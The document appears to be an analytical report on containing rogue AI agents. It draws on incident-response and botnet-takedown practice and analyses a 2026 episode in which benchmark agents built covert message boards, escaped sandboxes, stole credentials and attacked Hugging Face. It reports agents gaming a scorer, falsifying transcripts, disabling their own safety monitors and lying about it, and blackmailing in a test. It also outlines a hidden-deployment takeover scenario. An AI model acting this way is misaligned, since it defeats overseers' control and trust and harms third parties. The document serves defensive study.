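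### Cut now or map first

Suppose the security team finds one stolen password. If the team cancels it immediately, the intruder can no longer use it but learns that someone is watching. If the team first spends two days looking for other footholds, it may find them all, but the intruder has two more days to do harm.

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), written by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, argues for patience. It lists early blocking and early password resets among the common mistakes of incident handling. Servers are cheap, so an intruder whose server is blocked can move to another, and the defenders lose sight of the traffic they were following. The agencies compare blocking one address after another to "whack-a-mole". An intruder who loses one password probably has others or can create new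 ones. Some intruders respond to discovery by doing more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

Intruders may also be watching the responders. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from the FBI and other agencies, describes spies who entered telephone companies and other networks and broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. A clumsy response on one network could also prompt them to hide better on others. The advisory recommends learning the full extent of their access where possible, then removing all of it at the same time.

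But waiting carries serious risks. An intruder can use the time to gain further privileges or enter more systems, and NIST warned in 2012 that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets an intruder use its machines to attack others. Nelson and colleagues still say that delaying on purpose can be dangerous, and tell teams to consult their lawyers first.

Whether to cut off a known foothold immediately or map the others first depends on how much damage the intruder would do during the mapping, how much the mapping would reduce the chance of a return, and what a return would cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder does $10,000 of damage an hour and that mapping all the footholds would take 48 hours. If the team cuts off the one foothold it knows about, there is an 80% chance that the intruder will return through another, which would cost $1 million. If the team maps first,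 that chance falls to 20%.

Mapping before cutting allows an additional $480,000 in damage but saves an expected $600,000, so the team should wait. At $20,000 an hour, the additional damage would be $960,000, and the team should cut at once. The break-even point is $12,500 an hour. If an AI attack did $100,000 of damage an hour, mapping would have to take less than six hours to be worthwhile for the same expected saving.

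Defenders also have options in between. The five agencies suggest quietly reducing an account's privileges, so that the intruder can do less without necessarily realising why. If that halved the damage in the $20,000 case, mapping would be worthwhile again. Some organisations redirect an intruder into a sandbox and watch their activity there, though this also delays removal.

The advice to map first comes largely from espionage cases, where an intruder may have been reading mail for months and two more days make little difference. It fits poorly when ransomware is spreading through a hospital. The agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 were closer to the ransomware case, since they worked quickly and harmed other people.

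Cutting access can trigger damage. NIST gives the example of a malicious process that regularly sends a signal to another computer. When responders disconnect the machine, the signal fails, and the process overwrites or encrypts the hard drive. An AI could notice that it had lost its connection and decide what to do next, without needing a prearranged signal.

### Removing everything together

The most detailed public plan for simultaneous removal dates from 2021. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, network management software from the company SolarWinds, and used it to enter US government networks. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, from the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies how to remove the intruders. The main steps are:

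1. Work out which machines and accounts the intruders could have reached.
2. Disconnect the whole network from the internet.
3. Reset the master account that issues login tickets, twice.
4. Delete the known malware and rebuild the machines that the intruders altered.
5. Change every other password and key.
6. Restart all the machines and check that staff have finished every step.
7. Reconnect when senior leaders are confident in the result.

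CISA insists that agencies disconnect affected systems first, then remove malicious programs, and only then change passwords. Disconnecting stops the intruders from responding while staff work. If an agency changed its passwords while malicious programs were still running, the intruders might capture the new ones.

The first step can grow quickly because access spreads from machine to machine. If the intruders controlled a computer, the responders have to treat every password on it as stolen and any system later entered with those passwords as compromised. An agent that has read a file of keys creates the same problem, even if the logs show that it used only one.

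Replacing credentials, which security staff call rotation, is also harder than it sounds. On many Windows networks, users receive digital tickets that prove who they are, and one master account signs all of them. Someone with that account's secret can forge a ticket for any user, even after every user has chosen a new password. Windows keeps the master account's last two passwords valid, so staff have to reset it twice to lock out the intruder, and the first reset has to reach every server before they start the second.

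Rebuilding means erasing a machine and reinstalling it from a trustworthy source. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, because a backup might restore the intruder along with the data. They say an organisation facing a very skilled intruder may even have to replace its hardware.

SoS-VO's *CISA* reports that the plan required three to five days without the internet, and CISA told agency leaders to expect complex and resource-intensive work. The invented AI company would lose its connection to 320,000 people during that time. This is a strong reason to isolate only part of the network if the map shows that the intruder never left that part.

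Responders also need to save evidence before they remove anything. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may contain running programs, open connections and passwords. The five agencies advise collecting this material first and keeping logs for at least a year. For an AI agent, this evidence would include its prompts, its memory files, the commands it ran and a record of what it sent elsewhere. Without it, the team may be unable to tell whether another copy exists. But copying an agent's memory takes time, and the agent keeps running meanwhile unless the team can freeze it first.

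### The three methods compared

| | Military planning | Botnet takedown | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people look for | The centre of gravity, and weak points among the things it needs | The channel that all the bots depend on | Every foothold the intruder could use |
| What counts as success | The opponent can't reach its objective | The operators can't command the bots | The intruder has no way back, and normal service has resumed |
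| What people expect to return | An opponent that adapts, perhaps relying on a different centre | The operators, with new servers and newly infected computers | The same intruder or another, if an entry point remains |

The methods differ partly because police and companies control different computers. Police target the channel because the infected computers belong to strangers. A company can search its own computers, so it has less reason to settle for closing a channel. A misaligned AI might be on both kinds of computer, so its responders could need both methods on the same day.

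Takedowns and incident response can also interfere with each other. If police seize an AI's outside server while a company is still mapping its footholds inside, the seizure may alert the AI to the investigation. The GameOver Zeus and SolarWinds plans avoided part of this problem by preparing many removals and carrying them out close together. Responders would have to agree on the timing before anyone acted, which may be unrealistic when agents are causing harm every minute.

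Eradication also needs a stricter standard than the other two methods use. The GameOver Zeus operation counted as a successful botnet takedown in July 2014, even though most of the malware was still installed. An incident responder would have called this containment, not eradication.

### Where an AI agent differs from a bot

A bot that loses its controller is mostly inert. Chapman (2011), in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, describes malicious code that remained on infected machines but that nobody could command. Conficker could still spread on its own, but it couldn't choose a new target or find another way to reach its authors.

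Closing a shared channel, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, would make it harder for copies of an AI agent to work together, but any copy with its own weights and chips might carry on alone. The same step that contains a million bots may therefore leave a few hundred agents still attacking, with no common plan for responders to read. In that case, responders have to target the compute or each machine's network connections.

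The botnet analogy holds much better for an agent that uses the developer's model over the internet, because the model's decisions then arrive over that connection. If the developer cancels the API key, the harness on the customer's computer can do about as little as a Conficker bot cut off from its controllers, unless someone has set it up to switch to another model.

Uninstall commands are less promising against an AI agent. Emotet's bots ran the police update because it arrived through the proper channel in the proper form, whereas an agent can read a shutdown message and decide whether to comply. It may well obey, but responders shouldn't rely on that when its behaviour is the reason they are shutting it down. It would be better to have the operating system kill the process, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation but does require control of the machine.

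A sinkhole could still help to locate agents. If defenders took over an address that the agents used for messages, they would see which machines connected to it, as they did with Conficker. However, an agent might notice that the replies had changed and warn the others by another route. Defenders might learn more by recording the traffic before interfering, so they would again have to choose between cutting communications now and mapping the network first.

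Incident response was designed for intruders who make their own decisions, so it carries over to a misaligned AI better than botnet takedowns do. It may even be easier against an AI in one respect. A human intruder who loses access to a network can try again, but if a rogue AI exists only on a company's computers, removing every copy leaves no intruder to try again.

Keeping the response secret may be the harder part. A human spy has to break into the administrators' mail, but an AI agent may have permission to read it, along with the staff's chat, code and incident tickets, so the agencies' advice to communicate outside the affected network is even more important here. The security team may also rely on an AI assistant to search its logs. If that assistant runs on the same model as the rogue agents, the team should switch to a different model or search by hand, and the mapping will take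 longer.

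## The case that people are the decisive requirement

People own and pay for everything an AI runs on, so on one view they are the requirement that matters most. Responders can seize chips and cancel passwords, but people will replace both if they still want the system running or don't know that anything is wrong.

Four groups might keep a misaligned AI running: staff who see nothing wrong, users who would miss it, people it has deceived, paid or threatened, and criminals or governments willing to shelter it. These groups call for different treatment. Telling staff the truth may be enough to end their support, but that would not work on criminals who already know it and shelter the system anyway.

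### Staff who see nothing wrong

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, was one of three outside investigators who studied how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August she described how a similar group of agents might take over an AI company, and she expanded on this in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Her argument has five steps:

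1. Agents inside the company start a hidden deployment. It uses a small share of the company's computing power, enough for 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents that no human launched.
2. These agents weaken the monitoring and security systems that might reveal them.
3. Staff go on supplying chips and training better models, because nothing looks wrong.
4. The hidden agents bring each new model into the group, by sending it instructions or by tampering with its training data.
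5. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of future models. If governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, the group may be able to seize power outside the company too.

The agents might begin this even without a wish to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. Agents given an impossible task might start other agents to help them cheat. Cotra's forecast also covers only the first step. She thought leading agents would probably be capable of it within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

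Critics have asked how such a deployment could go unnoticed when chips are scarce and expensive. That depends on its size. Suppose that 24 H100 chips can serve 50 agents at once, and that the company has a million such chips, each worth $3 an hour. A hundred agents would use 48 chips and cost $3,456 a day, which nobody would spot in the accounts. Ten thousand would use 4,800 chips, about 0.5% of the total, and cost $345,600 a day, as much as a substantial research project, so somebody would probably ask whose it was. This fits METR's finding from early 2026 that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

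Others replied that the July attack was an engineering failure and a predictable result of giving persistent agents impossible tasks. Cotra partly agrees. The agents were taking a hacking test whose creators estimated that 30–40% of the problems were unintentionally impossible, and she thinks this mattered more than the test's subject. But she notes that an OpenAI agent also broke out of containment during a biology task because a tool it needed was missing. Developers can fix the faulty tasks they know about, but they'll probably keep setting others by accident.

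The best evidence against an imminent takeover comes from Cotra's investigation, which found that the agents barely thought about humans. On 19 July, after agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, they acted so conspicuously that the security team quickly shut them down. Cotra suspects that this carelessness could easily have changed. The agents put great effort into fooling an automated scorer because they had read that it would check their work, and they might have put the same effort into fooling people if they had read that people would check it. Nobody could test this, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

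Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, finds her story very concerning but thinks AI may not start improving itself at full speed until the 2030s. Cotra replied that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice a hidden deployment, though not necessarily enough. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Patel as saying that the July agents could already have set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the damage would be obvious by now.

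If Cotra is right, the deployment's most valuable supporters are people who would turn against it as soon as they found out about it. A company could look for the deployment by matching every job on its chips to a named person who confirms having started that job. Nobody would need to understand what the agents want or rely on their account of what they are doing.

### Users who would miss it

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

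Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it, and 6% did both. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Lai argues that taking away users' choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, though the study shows only a correlation between the two. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they may not represent users in general.

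OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". Gizmochina's *Over 22,000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept to its decision this time because only 0.1% of users still chose the model. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have made similar complaints, for example in the forum post *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*.

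The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months, even though it had serious faults. In tests by the evaluation lab Transluce, reported by Platformer, chatbots talked to simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of its chats, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, did so in about 6%. Some users may have loved GPT-4o for the agreeableness that made it unsafe. Its defenders also organised themselves, so an AI might gain this kind of support without asking for it.

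Still, OpenAI was replacing a product rather than containing a dangerous system, so it could give in without much risk. A company whose agents were attacking hospitals would have a much better reason to refuse, and many of the same users would presumably agree with it.

Users might also rebuild part of what responders had removed. Lai cites research by Banks which found that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services. An agent's users could do something similar with its saved conversations and memory files. The rebuilt agent wouldn't have the original weights, but it might repeat the behaviour that led to the shutdown.

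### People whom an AI deceives, pays or threatens

Experiments suggest that the models of 2024 and 2025 could already change people's minds at least as well as other people could. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 models argued about political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%, but both made its claims less accurate.

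Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned a bonus when they succeeded. More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz, in which the persuaders argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. People chose the answer they were urged to choose about 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude, and 60% of the time when it was a human. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 46% and 35%.

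An escaped AI would need people to give it something more valuable than a changed quiz answer, such as a password or a server. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested something closer to this in late 2024, when they sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a harmful link) to 101 volunteers. When an AI researched the targets and wrote the emails by itself, 54% of people clicked. Human experts did equally well, while ordinary junk mail got 12%. If three employees each had an independent 54% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicked would be 90%. But a click doesn't hand over a password, and volunteers who have agreed to receive emails may click more readily than busy staff.

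Agents have deceived people outside experiments too. Cotra recounts that during the Hugging Face attack, one agent submitted a code change that would have given it further access, with a description that made the change look innocent. Patel adds that in testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos was willing to trick people into helping it.

An agent with money may not need to deceive people to get their help. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, where the model could pay a partner company's staff by the hour to restock the shelves. In February 2026 the website RentAHuman began letting agents book people for errands. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. Responders might therefore be able to manipulate a rogue agent through the people it hires.

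An AI system could also use threats. In a test Anthropic published in June 2025, a model working for a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen at a real company.

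None of this evidence shows an agent keeping a group of human helpers together for weeks, which an outside copy would probably need to do. Getting someone to click once or run one errand is much easier.

### Hosts who know what they are sheltering

Some companies, known as bulletproof hosts, rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. Governments can disrupt these companies, but not always for long. The United States imposed sanctions on one of them, Aeza Group, in July 2025, and by November it was doing the same to a front company that Aeza had used to continue its business. A rogue AI could rent from such a host like any other customer, though a large model also needs linked AI chips, which are harder to find than ordinary servers.

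A government could offer far more chips and protection from foreign police. It might want to study the AI or use it against a rival. But sheltering the AI would mean trusting a system that had already escaped its developer's control, and the government could instead run a stolen copy of the weights under its own supervision. There seems to be no public case of a government or a criminal host knowingly sheltering a rogue AI.

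### Whether responders can cut off human help

Staff who unknowingly support a rogue deployment are a good target under the tests for a critical vulnerability. The rogue agents need what these staff supply, a warning can reach the staff in minutes, and the agents can't easily replace someone who has access to a data centre. But a warning may not be enough if managers put revenue first.

Strangers are a poor target because an AI can easily replace them. Suppose an escaped agent offers money to 10,000 people and one in a thousand agrees, giving it ten helpers. If public warnings cut the rate of agreement by 90%, the agent would get one helper on average and would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The warnings would achieve little if it needed only one person to open a cloud account. Stricter identity checks at the cloud provider would probably do more, because every helper would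 have to pass them.

The threat of prosecution may deter people who know what they are helping. But it could also make people the AI has deceived delete their messages and keep quiet because they fear arrest. Responders could promise not to prosecute deceived helpers who come forward quickly and hand over their records.

An AI with its own money and access might need very few willing helpers. It could rent chips through an automated service, and the data centre's staff would serve it like any other customer. The AI would still need those staff, but responders would have to know which account to close before they could ask the staff to stop. Responders would then be cutting off computing power, and the staff would matter mainly because one of them could close the account.

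Treating users as part of the opponent also has drawbacks. Strange and Iron count strong-willed populations among an enemy's moral centres of gravity, so a planner who followed the method mechanically could list GPT-4o's defenders as a target. Spying on those users or trying to discredit them would punish them for lawful complaints. It would also lose their help, and regular users may be the first to notice that an agent has started to behave differently.

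Giving users notice and a substitute model takes less effort. Lai cites research suggesting that people adapt better to changes they can choose than to changes a company imposes. Responders can't give 15 days' notice in an emergency, but they can quickly explain what has happened, let people recover their work and offer them another model.

### What the responders themselves need

Military planners also analyse their own side, and the same table works for a response team.

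| What responders must do | What they need | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Trustworthy monitoring | An agent weakens the monitoring or falsifies the records |
| Work out what happened | Tools that don't depend on the suspect model | The tool misleads them or refuses the work |
| Decide what to cut | Someone awake with authority to act | The alert arrives at night and nobody reads it |
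| Make the cut | Working access to the controls | An agent with administrator rights locks them out |

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring switched off.

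OpenAI suggested that the agents may just have been too persistent, but said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Responders lose sight of the agents whatever the agents' motive. Companies should therefore run monitoring under permissions that the agents can't change, and treat a monitor that stops reporting as an alarm.

Records can also be wrong while the monitoring is still running. Cotra and the other investigators found at least 96 transcripts from July in which an agent ran one command and made the record show another. These agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but people read the same transcripts and could be misled too. A separate log on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have exposed the mismatch.

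The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the transcripts, and Platformer reports that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no specific lies, but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred."

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face's team because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team switched to an open model. A response team could avoid both problems by choosing a model from a different developer in advance, installing it on its own machines and testing it on evidence from an old attack.

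Good monitoring is useless if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on 27 June. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that after the breach, the company changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

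A weekend's delay in responding to an alert can decide whether containment succeeds. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agents have had 63 hours to act. Even with outgoing data limited to 100 megabits a second, they could have sent out 1.4 TB of weights twice in that time. Waking someone on Friday night would prevent this only if that person could cut the connection without waiting for a manager's approval.

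## What the incidents of 2026 showed

OpenAI calls the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Together, the two companies cut off most of what the agents needed, one thing after another, though neither planned its response around a centre of gravity. The published accounts are detailed enough to follow what the agents did each time.

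The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox and meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But all of them could install software from one shared package server, and some worked out how to leave notes on it for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

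Most of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They soon learned to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version did not check for this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### The alert on 27 June

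In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and also reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board or understand what it meant.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the package server and created two accounts for themselves. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

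So the first response took nothing away from the agents. They spent the next week installing programs on the server and sharing credentials. Late on 4 July, their traffic crashed the server, and the outage got OpenAI's attention, which the alert had not done.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have meant losing some test results. It probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, because the agents responsible came from runs that OpenAI started on 7 July. The staff would also have had to hold back new runs until they found out how isolated agents were talking to each other.

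### A new server and a new message board

On 5 July responders opened a security incident. They found an account, storage areas and planted programs that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New agents no longer received the shared credential, and the flaw that had made earlier agents administrators no longer did so.

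These steps removed credentials and one route to administrator rights. They also wiped the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that as an unintended side effect.

After the repair, three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the server failed, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt server came online. At 16:01 that day, 62 hours and 45 minutes after the rebuild, an agent made the first entry on a new message board.

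The repair was less durable than both intervals suggest, because the cybersecurity tests were paused for part of that time. The earliest run in METR's collection began at about 21:00 on 7 July. The agents reached the internet about three hours after that and started the board after 19 hours. METR's account suggests that the entry at 16:01 was only a test of what the server would allow. In that account, the first real message on the board came at about 23:00. By then, other agents had been exchanging messages elsewhere on the same server for some hours. Three hours after the first real message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

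The board could return after the rebuild without a surviving agent to restore it. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other board. It noticed that it could create folders on the server, and about seven hours later it realised that it could use the folder names to send messages. So the agents had come up with the idea independently at least twice in one day. A botnet usually returns because its operators rebuild it, but this network had no operator.

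OpenAI offers a partial explanation. It trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The tendency was probably in the weights, which the rebuild didn't touch. Anyone on the server could also create a folder without a password, so revoking credentials did nothing to stop the new board. What the responders removed was not a critical vulnerability, because the agents could communicate without it.

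### Hugging Face locks the agents out

Hugging Face was in a weaker position because it didn't know who was running the agents, so it couldn't stop them. It could only take back what they had gained on its own systems. It fixed the flaws, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. METR dates the lockout to 13 July. The same day, Hugging Face asked the cloud company Modal to shut the agents out of a customer's sandbox that they had been using as a base.

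This hit the agents' credentials, network routes and outside footholds at nearly the same time, much as the incident response guidance recommends. There is no sign that the agents got back in. METR describes how a few of them reacted. One found that its key had expired and considered making a new one, but waited. Another attributed the error to an overloaded server and also waited. A third posted on the message board that the key no longer worked.

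The agents might have tried harder if there had been more of them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not explain why. They belonged to batches with different start times and hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. METR therefore thinks something external stopped them, but it didn't check the ends of their transcripts. The attack had also turned up nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face's lockout clearly ended the agents' access, but it was only part of the reason activity dropped.

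The investigation depended on AI as well. After commercial models refused to process the evidence, the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, so the team had to pick out the few that mattered.

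Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered the link to its own agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face already had. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server.

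For a week, the company that could see the damage had no way to stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them but didn't know they had caused the damage. If the two companies had compared server names on 17 July, OpenAI might have shut the agents down before they attacked its own network on 19 July.

### What the earlier agents had left behind

On 13 July, the day of the lockout, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator passes, which let them make new passes whenever they liked. OpenAI didn't notice the theft. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model, working in a separate test, found the key and the code for using it in a part of the server that anyone could read. They made a new pass and became administrators again.

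The files the earlier agents left were enough to bring the problem back, as the note in the online shop's memory file had been. The agents hadn't kept a hidden program running or passed anything on directly. Responders who shut down every agent on 13 July would still have faced the same problem six days later unless they had also searched the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59 they controlled the machine that ran their container. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted later, would have required a pause before the agents read the secrets.

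The removals followed quickly. In the first hours of 20 July responders did the following:

- shut down six pods (the units in which a cluster runs software) that agents had created;
- disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for the message board;
- deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere and cut off the sandboxes' outgoing traffic. They also removed the package server from the research environment. Rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage took longer.

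Within about a day, OpenAI had stopped the running agents and acted against their channel, their accounts, their network access and much of what they had planted. It reports no return of the agents. Because these steps happened nearly at once, nobody can be certain which was decisive, but stopping the runs probably mattered most. The models ran only on OpenAI's computers, so once the runs stopped, nothing was left to use the channel, the accounts or the rest.

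### The checkpoint that OpenAI missed

After stopping the agents, OpenAI turned to the weights. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down and that its weights were locked. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which was getting little traffic.

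Six days after the family was supposedly shut down, part of it was still available on the developer's own machines, with no sign that an agent had hidden the file. If an AI did hide copies, they would be considerably harder to inventory. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers kept them, and begun to rekey the checkpoints.

Locking the research model didn't disrupt any customers, because none used it. The lock did limit the investigation, since METR couldn't run experiments on the model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

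GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, stayed in service. OpenAI justified this by saying that customers use the model with instructions and controls that the test had left out. In a new evaluation after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a test similar to the one that went wrong. If the result holds more widely, the instructions and controls around a model can matter as much as its weights, at least for agents that aren't trying to get around them.

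### Whether the leading coordinator was a centre of gravity

The agents had a leader that a planner could have found. On 9 July, the agent that started the main board was running short of its allotted budget when another agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The first agent sent the second a file of notes. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at fooling the scorer, and METR treats it as a key coordinator.

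Even so, METR estimates that it sent only about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over the attack on Hugging Face. Its influence reached somewhat further, because agents passed its work on to others. When METR traced 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received assignments that came from it, directly or through other agents.

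The coordinator wasn't the centre of gravity by Eikmeier's test, because any of the agents could do the essential work and other agents sent about 90% of the assignments. It also fails NATO's check, which requires that defeating the centre of gravity defeats the plan. Stopping the coordinator on 9 July might have set some projects back a few hours, but it would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents led.

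The unexplained stop on 12 July is a harsher test, because it removed all eleven of the agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Traffic on the board fell sharply, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, so the fall doesn't show how much these coordinators had contributed. Losing the leaders didn't stop the group. Over the next 24 hours the remaining agents collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, joined the company's private network and downloaded its source code. On 13 July a new coordinator was helping to organise the attack on OpenAI's package server, which gave agents administrator rights again.

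The message board is a better candidate, at least on Echevarria's reading, which takes the centre to be whatever holds the enemy's forces together. METR thinks the board helped the agents reach several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Eikmeier would still call the board a requirement, because it was a folder of messages and couldn't break into anything itself. It was worth closing under either label, but the agents had another within three days after responders wiped it.

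Responders could also have used the board instead of closing it. Agents coordinated by posting words such as HOLD, GO and VETO, and many followed them. One agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent wrote GO. Until 13 July, anyone who could reach the board could post under any name, so an OpenAI engineer might have gained some time by posting HOLD.

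The trick would have been unreliable, because agents also complained that others ignored their requests to pause. It would also have become harder on 13 July, when some agents began signing messages cryptographically after one mistakenly impersonated another. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents by the end of that day.

### How the rival views fared

| What the agents lost | When | What happened afterwards |
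|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials and one route to administrator rights | 5–6 July | Internet access returned in 47 hours, a message board in 63 hours and administrator rights in just over a week |
| Many running agents, for unknown reasons | 12 July | The rest carried on, and later agents rediscovered the board |
| Their access to Hugging Face | 13 July | OpenAI reports no further meaningful attack on it |
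| Their runs, board, accounts and network access together | 19–20 July | OpenAI reports no return |
| The weights of one model family | 23 July | OpenAI found one more checkpoint on 29 July |

The incidents support the case for cutting off computing power first. Stopping the runs worked, OpenAI could have done it from 27 June onwards, and it didn't require anyone to understand the agents' goals. The shutdown lasted because staff also blocked the test from restarting. Otherwise the computing power would have been easy to replace, since OpenAI was supplying it. When tests resumed on 7 July, the company itself launched tens of thousands of agents.

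**Weights.** Locking the research model's weights first would have achieved less. It would not have stopped agents already running or affected GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not have affected the different model behind the intrusion on 19 July. The weights mattered more after a clean-up, because new agents from the same model seem to have started with the habit of looking for a shared channel. That is a good reason to retrain a model before restarting it, or to withdraw it. People who would secure weights first worry mainly about a copy outside the developer's control, and the incident provides little evidence about that risk.

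**The shared channel.** Tactics used against botnets worked on the parts of the attack that resembled one. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. Once Hugging Face removed the script and closed the dataset route, the agents could no longer use those servers. Closing the agents' own board was less effective because they could invent another and had other channels. METR found some of them exchanging files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets.

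**Footholds.** The incident responders' advice to remove every foothold has the strongest support. Hugging Face removed the footholds it found and kept the agents out, while OpenAI's narrower repair on 5 and 6 July lasted less than two days. The stolen key also shows that overlooking even one file can matter.

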